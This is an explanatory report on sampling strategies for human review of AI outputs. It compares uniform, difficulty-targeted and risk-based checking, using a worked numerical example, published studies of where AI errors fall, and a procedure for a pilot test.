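# Difficulty-targeted and uniform sampling in the review of AI outputs

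## The review problem, its terms and a worked case

Organisations that use AI systems to write code, answer customers or summarise documents usually have people check the results. Reviewers can rarely check everything, so somebody has to choose what they look at. People usually pick the results that look hard, such as a contract with many cross-references or a question with three conditions. They could instead choose results at random, or check those where a mistake would do the most harm. The best method depends on what the review is for and on where the errors are, which nobody knows beforehand.

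### Why reviewers sample

Reviewers have to choose what to check because their time is limited. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, 10,000 outputs need 2,000 hours, and a team with 100 hours can check 500 of them, or 5%. When outputs need more time than reviewers have, reviewers must either skip some or check each one less thoroughly. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Naito offers the inequality as a hypothesis about institutions and has not calibrated it.

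Both things happened at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes). By the end of the study, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

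The results come from one company that is keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. They also found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure would miss many defects. They leave open how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output.

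A team with 100 hours to review 10,000 outputs could skim them all, spending 36 seconds on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that suggests the checks would be worse. When a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid. Sampling lets the team check some outputs thoroughly but leaves the rest unchecked. The team also has a clear record of which outputs nobody has looked at, whereas a quick approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

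### Terms

An *output* is one unit of AI work that a reviewer can judge right or wrong, such as an answer, a summary or a code change. An *error* is an output that is wrong. The *review budget* is the number of reviews, or the amount of reviewer time, available for a batch of outputs. A *stratum* is a group of outputs, such as summaries of more than ten pages, that is defined before review and sampled separately. The *stakes* of an output are the loss that would follow if it were wrong and nobody noticed. For example, a wrong dose in a discharge letter has far higher stakes than a clumsy greeting.

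*Uniform sampling* picks outputs for review at random, with the same known chance for each. That chance is the output's *selection probability*. A reviewer who scrolls down a list and clicks on whatever looks interesting is not sampling uniformly, because each output's selection probability is unknown.

*Difficulty-targeted review* directs more of the checks, or all of them, to outputs whose tasks look hard. *Apparent difficulty* is how hard a task looks to a person before anyone has checked the output. An AI system may easily complete a task that looks hard or fail on one that looks trivial. How often apparent difficulty matches the difficulty for the system is an empirical question.

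The remaining option is to choose by stakes, checking the discharge letters before the newsletters however difficult each is. *Risk-based sampling* is the broader term for any scheme that sets the rate of checking by how likely an error is, how serious it would be, or both. Difficulty-targeted review is one such scheme, which uses a person's impression of difficulty in place of an estimate of how likely an error is.

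Financial auditors have long had the same options. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets out three ways to select items: take all of them, take specific ones, or take a sample. In the auditing standard, "sampling" refers only to methods that give every item some chance of selection, because the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the whole set. By that definition, a reviewer who checks only hard-looking outputs is not sampling the batch. The easy-looking outputs have no chance of selection, so the review yields no information about them. Monetary unit sampling is the auditors' counterpart to choosing by stakes. They draw individual pounds from an account and examine the items that contain those pounds, so a £50,000 invoice is far more likely to be selected than a £50 one.

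### Four purposes of review

The best choice of checks depends on the purpose of the review. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguished two purposes of software testing. A tester looking for failures should try unusual inputs that are likely to cause them, while a tester seeking confidence in a program's daily performance needs inputs that resemble typical use, which may seldom reveal a failure.

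Reviewers of AI outputs may seek failures for two purposes, to catch errors and to discover new kinds of failure. They may also want to estimate an error rate or decide whether to accept a batch, both of which require a sample that supports confidence.

**Catching errors before they do harm.** Every error that a reviewer finds and corrects counts as a gain, and every error left unreviewed counts as a loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measure the loss as the fraction of wrong answers that go unreviewed under a fixed budget. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets a limit on a similar fraction. An automated judge gives each AI response a confidence score, and the scores guide human review so that at most a chosen share of the responses a person would call unsafe goes unreviewed. On one of the two test sets, the scores averaged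 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones. A person's sense that a task looks hard may be a much weaker guide than these scores.

Reviewers also need to be able to correct the errors they find. Park and colleagues built a test set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and compared two ways of choosing 144 to review. One ranked answers by suspicion alone, and the other also considered how fixable and how serious each error was. With both rankings, nearly all 144 selected answers were wrong. But the source material was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by suspicion alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the other ranking. The size of this gap may not carry over to real work, because the errors were artificial and fixed rules determined which ones counted as correctable.

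**Estimating the error rate.** A manager may want to know what share of last month's outputs was wrong, perhaps to compare two systems or to see whether a new version is worse. For this purpose, the checked outputs must represent the unchecked ones in a known way, and the number of errors found doesn't matter in itself. A sample with extra hard cases doesn't meet this requirement unless the reviewer knows the selection probabilities and corrects for them.

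Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used one audit to find an automatic scorer's failures and another to estimate its accuracy. The study asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and the scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. The first audit drew 550 responses and oversampled difficult ones, while the second drew 288 responses balanced across models and prompts. Under one prompt, the proportion of the scorer's flags that were judged correct was 0.667 among the difficult responses and 0.958 in the balanced audit. Anyone who took the lower figure for the scorer's general accuracy would have thought the scorer much worse than it was. The example illustrates this hazard but doesn't measure it well, because the groups were small (the higher figure is 23 flags out of 24) and another language model, not a person,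 judged the flags.

Uniform sampling is the simplest way to estimate a rate, though it need not be the most efficient. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm that must divide human checks among many AI tasks without knowing in advance how reliable the AI is on each. The paper's policy uses the results of early checks to assign later ones to the tasks where another check most reduces the estimate's error relative to its cost. This policy also targets checks, but by measured uncertainty rather than by how hard a task looks.

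**Deciding whether to accept a batch.** A client who receives 10,000 machine translations may only need to know whether to use them or send them back. Factories make the same decision about deliveries of parts using acceptance sampling. They inspect a random sample and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. The handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this as a middle road between no inspection and 100% inspection, and stresses that its main purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A sample large enough to expose a very bad batch can still be far too small to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%.

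**Discovering unknown kinds of failure.** A reviewer may also want to find kinds of failure that nobody has yet thought of. For this purpose, one clear example of a new kind is worth more than twenty of a known kind. The reason, according to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), is that systematic errors share a cause, so a single fix can remove many of them. The same guide warns that statements invented by a language model can be fluent and plausible, and that a casual reading may not reveal them. A reviewer who goes by appearances will therefore have trouble finding them.

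Targeting is difficult here because a reviewer can only aim at failures that somebody already suspects. Hamlet and Taylor argue that if the right groups of program inputs are the ones that expose unknown faults, then the right groups are unknown too. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an automated, guided search over prompt variations and found real model errors, but could not show that the search found more of them than uniform sampling with the same budget.

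### The worked case

These choices can be compared numerically with one example. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and the reviewer can check 500 of them. One hundred outputs (1%) are wrong, but the reviewer does not know how many are wrong or which ones. To a person, 2,000 of the tasks look hard and the other 8,000 look easy.

The batch also contains 200 high-stakes outputs, which make up 2% of each group, with 40 on hard-looking tasks and 160 on easy-looking ones. Stakes and apparent difficulty are therefore unrelated in this batch, so checking the outputs that look hard does not target the high-stakes ones. If high-stakes outputs are as likely to be wrong as the others in their group, about 2 of the 100 errors are high-stakes.

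The case has three versions, which differ only in where the errors lie. Apparent difficulty is a good guide to the errors in version A, a modest guide in version B, and no guide in version C. *Lift* measures how good a guide it is, as the error rate in the targeted group divided by the error rate in the whole batch.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 2,000 hard-looking outputs | 80 (4%) | 40 (2%) | 20 (1%) |
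| Errors among the 8,000 easy-looking outputs | 20 (0.25%) | 60 (0.75%) | 80 (1%) |
| Lift of the hard-looking group | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Errors that 500 uniform checks find on average: hard-looking + easy-looking | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The last row follows from the selection probability. With 500 checks for 10,000 outputs, each output has a 5% chance of being checked, whether it looks hard or easy. On average the sample therefore contains 5% of the 100 errors, which is 5. Counting the errors in each group separately gives the same total. A uniform sample of 500 contains on average 100 hard-looking outputs and 400 easy-looking ones. In version A these yield 100 × 4% = 4 errors and 400 × 0.25% = 1 error; in version B, 100 × 2% = 2 and 400 × 0.75% = 3; in version C, 100 × 1% = 1 and 400 × 1% = 4.

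The figure of 5 is an average over many possible samples. In about nine months out of ten, the count would fall between 2 and 8, so a month with 3 errors followed by a month with 7 is not evidence that the system has become worse. The calculation also assumes that every review takes the same time and that a reviewer who checks a wrong output always recognises the error. In practice, both assumptions will often fail.

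Uniform sampling catches only 5 out of 100 errors. The other 95 go out unreviewed, and the sample reaches on average only 10 of the 200 high-stakes outputs. However, the number of errors it catches does not depend on the reviewer's sense of what is hard. Difficulty-targeted review relies on that sense to allocate the whole budget, and the reviewer has to commit the budget before knowing which of the three versions is true, because the batch looks the same in all of them, with 10,000 outputs of which 2,000 look hard.

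## What studies show about apparent difficulty and AI errors

A real batch may resemble version A or version C, depending on how closely AI errors follow difficulty. Researchers have measured difficulty in three ways: how hard people expect a task to be, how hard the AI model rates it, and how long a skilled person takes to do it. Only the first measures apparent difficulty, and a result for one measure may not hold for the others.

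The claim that errors do not concentrate on hard tasks can also mean two things. It can mean that hard-looking tasks go wrong no more often than easy-looking ones, as in version C, or that most errors are on easy-looking tasks, which is true in version B as well. In version B, a hard-looking output is almost three times as likely to be wrong as an easy-looking one, but 60 of the 100 errors are on easy-looking tasks because there are four times as many easy-looking tasks as hard-looking ones. Published evidence mostly contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second.

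### Difficulty as people judge it

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task. The models had to add numbers, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions and transform information, for example by reworking a conference agenda. Each kind of task came in 15 wordings, because a model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on another.

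To measure difficulty, the researchers asked participants to estimate how likely people were to fail. For most kinds of task, they then picked a measurable feature that tracked these estimates, such as the number of carries in a sum or the length of an anagram. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50 and a 16-letter anagram scores 97. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist reviewer might order the tasks differently.

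Every model gave fewer correct answers as the tasks became harder for people, and the correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Yet the models made errors even on the easiest tasks. None of the LLaMA models answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly, and the GPT models failed on some very easy anagrams, city questions and transformations. The only exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect at low to medium difficulty.

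Newer models improved mostly on harder tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on questions of medium and high difficulty but showed no clear gain on easy ones. This kind of progress makes apparent difficulty a worse guide to the remaining errors. Suppose a new model removed 60 of the 80 errors on hard-looking outputs in version A and none of the 20 on easy-looking ones. Total errors would fall from 100 to 40, but the lift would fall from 4 to 2.5, and half of the remaining errors would be on outputs that look easy.

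In another human study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or whether they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. This mistake was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. Participants could tell which tasks were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. Difficulty-targeted review therefore sends people to the outputs with the highest error rate but does not make them better at recognising the errors.

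The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2020 to 2023, and it excluded systems that use external tools or reason at length before answering.

### Errors on simple tasks in later models

Some apparent AI errors on easy tasks are errors in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took questions from fifteen popular test sets and inspected by hand every question at least one of several leading models got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. In one set of simple arithmetic problems, faulty questions caused about three quarters of the apparent errors.

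The remaining errors were genuine. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every set, except for the three simplest sets of maths problems. Counts for two of the models show how differently errors can fall:

| Task set (number of questions) | Errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Errors by o3-mini (high reasoning effort) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic (150) | 0 | 0 |
| Grade-school word problems (274) | 3 (1.1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
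| High-school maths (268) | 21 (7.8%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| What a pronoun refers to (195) | 3 (1.5%) | 14 (7.2%) |

Most people would expect the high-school maths to be the hardest of these, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was. A reviewer who checked the maths answers first would find most of that model's errors, but with o3-mini would neglect the pronoun questions, which had almost ten times the error rate of the maths. An impression of difficulty that works for one system can therefore fail for another. In one of the pronoun questions, a person stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. The counts are small and the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may no longer make these particular mistakes.

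Vendrow and colleagues also traced some errors to causes that no reviewer could see in the task. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738, although 737 was already a whole number. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number, though these problems look no harder than others.

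Small changes of wording can have similar effects. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 46 models 541 simple instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum word count, along with nine close variants of each. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the originals but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of the instructions. This drop is partly due to the stricter measure, since a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only about 66% of the time.

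Rewording instructions without changing what they ask for is a better test of apparent difficulty. GPT-5 followed the original and all three rewordings for 90.4% of the instructions. For another 5.5%, it followed the original but failed at least one rewording. Dong and colleagues did not measure difficulty, but a person would presumably find the rewordings equally easy, so apparent difficulty could not have identified the ones GPT-5 failed.

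### People and models compared in 2026

Recent studies that compare people with models find some overlap in what they get wrong, but the overlap is often weak. Most of these studies record whether people succeeded at a task, which is not quite the same as whether the task looked hard to them.

*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 47% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that everyone missed. The researchers examined these puzzles but found no single cause. For a reviewer, this means that a strong model may usually solve a puzzle that people get wrong.

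The link may also depend on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small language models on obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read. Among models trained to reason step by step, accuracy on each task correlated moderately with human accuracy (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match). Models trained for coding or following instructions, but not for reasoning, showed almost no correlation. The most accurate model was not the one whose failures most resembled people's.

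For factual questions, a model's familiarity with the topic seems to matter more than the level of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) took the six topics on which models did worst in a French quiz and gave the questions to five French speakers. Their performance declined gradually from beginner to expert level. The models stayed close to random guessing at every level, so on these topics they were about as likely to get a beginner question wrong as an expert one. The human sample was small, and the researchers chose the topics because models did badly on them. The researchers suggest that the amount of text about a topic in the training data may explain the pattern.

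For some tasks, the order of difficulty is even reversed between people and models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models the tasks that behavioural economists use to make participants work for a reward. All the models did perfectly on addition, which economists regard as mentally demanding, but they did poorly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which is tedious for people but not difficult. *BrainBench* (2026) collected 100 questions that its designers meant to be trivial for people and tricky for models. All eight models failed three of the questions in every run and answered ten correctly in every run. The study has no human results to confirm that the questions are trivial. Its designers also wrote the questions to trip up models, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often such questions turn up in ordinary work.

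### Difficulty as the model rates it

A model can rate a task's difficulty more cheaply than a person can, so its ratings are an attractive substitute for human ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested such ratings on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Thirty-eight models first rated each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and then, in separate sessions, tried to solve it several times. The ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in perfect step with rated difficulty). The figure pools models that may use the scale differently, so a single model's ratings might track its own errors better.

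The correlation was weak because the ratings identified only the hardest problems. Models solved 67% of the problems they rated easiest, 68% of the next group, 59% of the next and 38% of those they rated hardest. The hardest-rated group made up 17% of the cases and had an error rate of 62%, against 40% overall, so its lift was about 1.5. It contained only 27% of the errors. With an overall error rate of 40%, no group can have a lift above 2.5, so a lift of 1.5 means more here than it would in the worked case, but it is still far from good targeting.

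Akimitsu then added a short irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words, to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average. It fell more on problems that had seemed easy to the models, by 18 points in the easiest-rated group and 6 in the hardest. With the added passage, the lift of the hardest-rated group dropped to about 1.3. Documents from real work are full of irrelevant passages, so the ratings might be a poorer guide there than on clean exam problems.

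However, part of the difference between the groups arises because the passage could not lower accuracy on problems that models never solved without it. These made up 42% of the hardest-rated group and 14% of the easiest-rated group. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the difference in damage between easy-rated and hard-rated problems shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Akimitsu also remarks that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems that models rate as easy. This is plausible, but the experiment involved no reviewers, and nobody compared the models' ratings with human ones.

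### The time a skilled person needs

The strongest evidence that difficulty predicts failure comes from programming. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and related research. The tasks took skilled people from about a second to 30 hours. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. The longer a task took people, the less often the systems succeeded. A simple curve relating average success to the logarithm of human time fitted the data with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

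For each system, they modelled the chance of success as σ(β × (log h − log t)). Here t is the task's length, measured as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and h is the system's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply success falls with length, and the function σ converts the result into a probability. Systems succeeded 80% of the time at lengths four to six times shorter than h.

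If the factor is five, the odds of failure are 1 to 1 at the time horizon and 1 to 4 for a task that takes a fifth as long, so the odds quadruple each time a task gets five times longer. In version A, hard-looking outputs are wrong 16 times as often as easy-looking ones. By this rough estimate, the hard tasks would take people about 25 times as long as the easy ones. In version B, they would take only about three times as long.

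These conversions go well beyond what the data can support. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%, let alone the 99% of the worked case. Their tasks also ranged in length from seconds to more than a day, and a strong relationship between length and success over such a range can be nearly invisible among outputs that all take about ten minutes. Tasks that took people the same time still differed widely in how hard they were for the systems. At any given length, the systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that were novel or set in a changing environment.

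Reviewers also have to guess how long a task would take, and the answer depends on who does it. When METR tried its method on changes to its own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An expert who knows a project well is therefore likely to underestimate how often an AI system will fail on it.

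The time horizons are already out of date. The best system in the study, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. As horizons rise, tasks have to be longer before AI systems often fail at them, but the systems may still fail more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

*PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation at several levels of difficulty, shows the same pattern with smaller models. Wrong outputs, timeouts and crashes became more common as the problems got harder. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of programs that did not compile rose from 2% at the easiest level to 10% at the hardest level reported. Even at the easiest level, the programs passed only between 50% and 83% of the tests, depending on the model.

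### Predicting errors from the demands of a task

A single impression of difficulty combines several demands. A question may need obscure knowledge but little reasoning, or simple reasoning about a lot of text. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 scales to separate these demands, each grading one demand from 0 to 5 or more. The demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, the amount of material and how unusual the task is. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 test sets, and its grades agreed well with the consensus of five people.

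For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a statistical predictor on the grades and on that model's record of right and wrong answers. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, 0.81 on kinds of task the predictor had never seen, and 0.75 on new test sets.

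One can convert these AUROCs into lift by assuming, for simplicity, that the predictor's scores for right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer selects the 20% with the highest predicted risk. With an AUROC of 0.84, this fifth of the batch would contain about 71% of the errors, a lift of 3.5. With an AUROC of 0.75, it would contain about 54%, a lift of 2.7. Detailed grading of demands could therefore bring a batch fairly close to version A.

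A reviewer's quick impression that a task is hard is much cruder than the predictor, which uses 18 separate grades and an allowance for lucky guesses, and was trained on thousands of marked answers to identify which demands cause trouble for one particular model. The predictor is less reliable for reasoning models, which are now standard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reported that the predictor's AUROC on new test sets fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The most accurate model tested was o1, and the study had very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

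### Which kinds of work the claim fits

In programming and other work with many steps, error rates rise with difficulty, provided the tasks vary a lot in length. A reviewer checking both ten-minute fixes and day-long projects should expect a higher error rate in the projects. In early 2025, many models also made more errors on harder step-by-step maths problems, but the strongest reasoning models were already so good at school-level maths that their error rates differed little between easy and hard problems.

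Apparent difficulty is a much weaker guide to errors on short tasks that people do without effort, such as following a format, counting items or working out what a pronoun refers to. Nearly all of these tasks look easy, and the failures depend on wording or on quirks of the model. For factual questions, the obscurity of the subject may be a better warning than how hard the question sounds. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, the measure of difficulty that predicted errors on city questions was the obscurity of the city.

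When a batch mixes several kinds of work, people rank tasks of different kinds against each other by difficulty, but models do not fail in the same order. For example, people would rank the pronoun questions that o3-mini got wrong as easier than high-school maths. A person's ranking is more likely to match the model's when all the tasks are of one kind.

The evidence is thinnest for everyday office work. The closest match comes from the 2024 study, whose transformation tasks included extracting the domain from an email address and listing a patient's drugs alphabetically. Errors became more common as these tasks got harder, but the GPT and LLaMA models also failed on easy ones. The later studies mostly use exam questions, puzzles and code, so they give no direct estimate for summaries or replies to customers.

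These studies also involve much higher error rates than the worked case. Even o1 got 16% of the questions wrong in the study of task demands, and the best model in the economics experiment missed about one unaltered problem in six. A system that is wrong only 1% of the time may have stopped making most of the errors that difficulty would have predicted, so that the remaining ones look like slips. It may equally do easy work well and still fail on the few hard tasks it receives. For a mixed batch about which nothing else is known, a lift of around 2, as in version B, is a more defensible guess than 4 or 1.

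## Testing whether apparent difficulty predicts errors in your own outputs

A lift of about 2 is a guess based on other people's tasks and other systems. A team can measure the lift in its own outputs by reviewing a uniform sample and comparing the error rates of hard-looking and easy-looking tasks. In the worked case, this takes all 500 of one month's reviews.

### Running the pilot

1. Rate how hard each task looks before anyone knows whether the output is right. The raters should see the task without the output, and they should be the people whose judgement would later steer the checks. Once somebody has found a mistake in a summary, the document behind it may seem harder than it did before. The team should also fix the line between "hard-looking" and "easy-looking" now. With only a handful of errors, it is easy to find a line afterwards that makes difficulty look like a good guide.

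2. Draw a uniform sample from the complete list of outputs, including those that nobody would normally bother to open. At ten seconds a task, rating all 10,000 would take about 28 hours, so the team may prefer to draw the sample first and rate only those 500 tasks, which takes less than an hour and a half. Either order works if both steps come before the review.

3. Review the sample in shuffled order with the ratings hidden. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend the same precaution to lawyers who check a search through documents. Their reviewer does not know which group a document came from, how an earlier reviewer labelled it or what score the software gave it. They cite research showing that such knowledge influences reviewers whatever their motives, and that even the order of the documents does. Blinding can't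 be complete in a pilot, because the reviewer has to read the task and will form an impression of it. It helps if somebody else did the rating.

4. Compare the error rates and compute the lift. In a uniform sample, the lift is the hard-looking group's share of the errors divided by its share of the outputs. If 4 of the 5 errors are on hard-looking outputs, which make up 20% of the sample, the lift is 80% ÷ 20% = 4. A binomial calculator gives a 95% interval for the share of errors, and dividing both ends by 20% turns it into an interval for the lift.

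### What 500 reviews can reveal

The table shows the result for each version of the worked case if the pilot finds exactly the average number of errors in each group. The last row gives the chance of finding at least that many errors on hard-looking outputs if difficulty made no difference.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 hard-looking outputs | 4 | 2 | 1 |
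| Errors in 400 easy-looking outputs | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Estimated lift | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 95% interval for the lift | 1.4 to 5.0 | 0.3 to 4.3 | 0.03 to 3.6 |
| Chance of such a result if difficulty made no difference | 0.6% | 26% | 67% |

Version A gives good evidence that errors concentrate on hard-looking outputs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The interval runs from 1.4 to almost 5, the highest lift possible for a group that makes up a fifth of the batch. Version B does not give good evidence of this, because chance alone would produce a result like it about one time in four. Its interval includes both no effect and the lift of 4 in version A.

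Results from real pilots will vary around these averages. With Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, the difference would be significant at the 5% level in about three out of four pilots in version A, but only about one out of six in version B. A pilot with no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter.

The number of reviews needed to tell two error rates apart depends mostly on the gap between them. For rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the size of each group is

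n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 reviews per group. For the rates in version A, 4% and 0.25%, it gives about 230 per group, though the approximation is rough when one group contains so few errors.

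Only a fifth of a uniform sample looks hard, so a team would need 11,500 uniform reviews, more than the whole batch, to include 2,300 hard-looking outputs. Version B is a little easier to test because its rates are 2% and 0.75%, and the surplus of easy-looking outputs also helps, but it would still take about 5,400 uniform reviews, or almost eleven months of the budget. A pilot of 500 reviews can reveal a strong concentration of errors among hard-looking outputs but not a weak one.

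### Why past review records cannot replace the pilot

A team can't replace the pilot with a count of where its past reviews found errors if it chose those outputs because they looked hard. Suppose that in version C, where difficulty makes no difference, the team checks 450 hard-looking outputs and 50 easy-looking ones each month. With an error rate of 1% in both groups, after a year it will have found about 54 errors on hard-looking outputs and 6 on easy-looking ones. Difficulty may seem to predict errors, but the nine-to-one ratio comes entirely from how the team divided its checks.

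Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening result was abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 imaginary patients, 100 with an abnormal scan and 400 with a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50, then biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

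In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result to all patients with that result. In the example, 50 out of 75 becomes about 67 out of 100, and 5 out of 40 becomes 50 out of 400. The scan therefore caught only about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

The same correction works on the review log if the team recorded how many outputs it checked in each group. The 54 errors came from 5,400 checks and the 6 errors from 600, so the rate is 1% in both. But a team that checked no easy-looking outputs can't use the correction. It also assumes that, within each group, the chance of a check was unrelated to whether the output was wrong. If reviewers checked easy-looking outputs only after customers complained, that group's error rate would appear far higher than it really is. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*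 gives the same warning about doctors who order the definitive test partly because of other information about the patient.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure may depend on one or two cases. When Cronin and Vickers changed the number of diseased patients found behind normal scans from 2 to 1, the corrected share of cases caught rose from 77% to 87%, and with none found it rose to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which doctors verified only 10%, mostly those with high test results. The corrected estimate of the test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 patients who had all received the definitive test. Years of targeted records may likewise contain very little information about easy-looking outputs.

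### How targeted checking can reinforce itself

The distortion can grow when a team uses its records to decide where to check next. Researchers have studied this feedback loop in predictive policing, where police use software to choose patrol areas based on past crime records.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, but estimates based on a public health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The researchers ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a predictive policing company, on the police records for each day of 2011. It mostly selected neighbourhoods already over-represented in the records. They then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those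 crimes to the records. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

This was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use predictions that any police force had acted on. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The study is therefore better evidence of how the loop works than of what PredPol did in practice.

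*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model to prove that such a loop can occur even when officers discover crime at its true rate. In the model, an urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in another. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the only officer goes to. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

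If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second area. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so no one could tell from the records that the rates are the same. In version C of the worked case, a team that allocated checks this way and started with nine tenths of its recorded errors on hard-looking outputs would, on average, keep sending nine tenths of its checks to those outputs.

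A team that only wants to catch errors may not mind concentrating its reviews on the slightly worse group, but it would no longer be able to tell if the gap was small or had closed. Errors that customers report could help, because they can come from outputs that nobody checked. Ensign and colleagues included crimes reported by residents in their model and found that these reports weakened the feedback loop without removing it.

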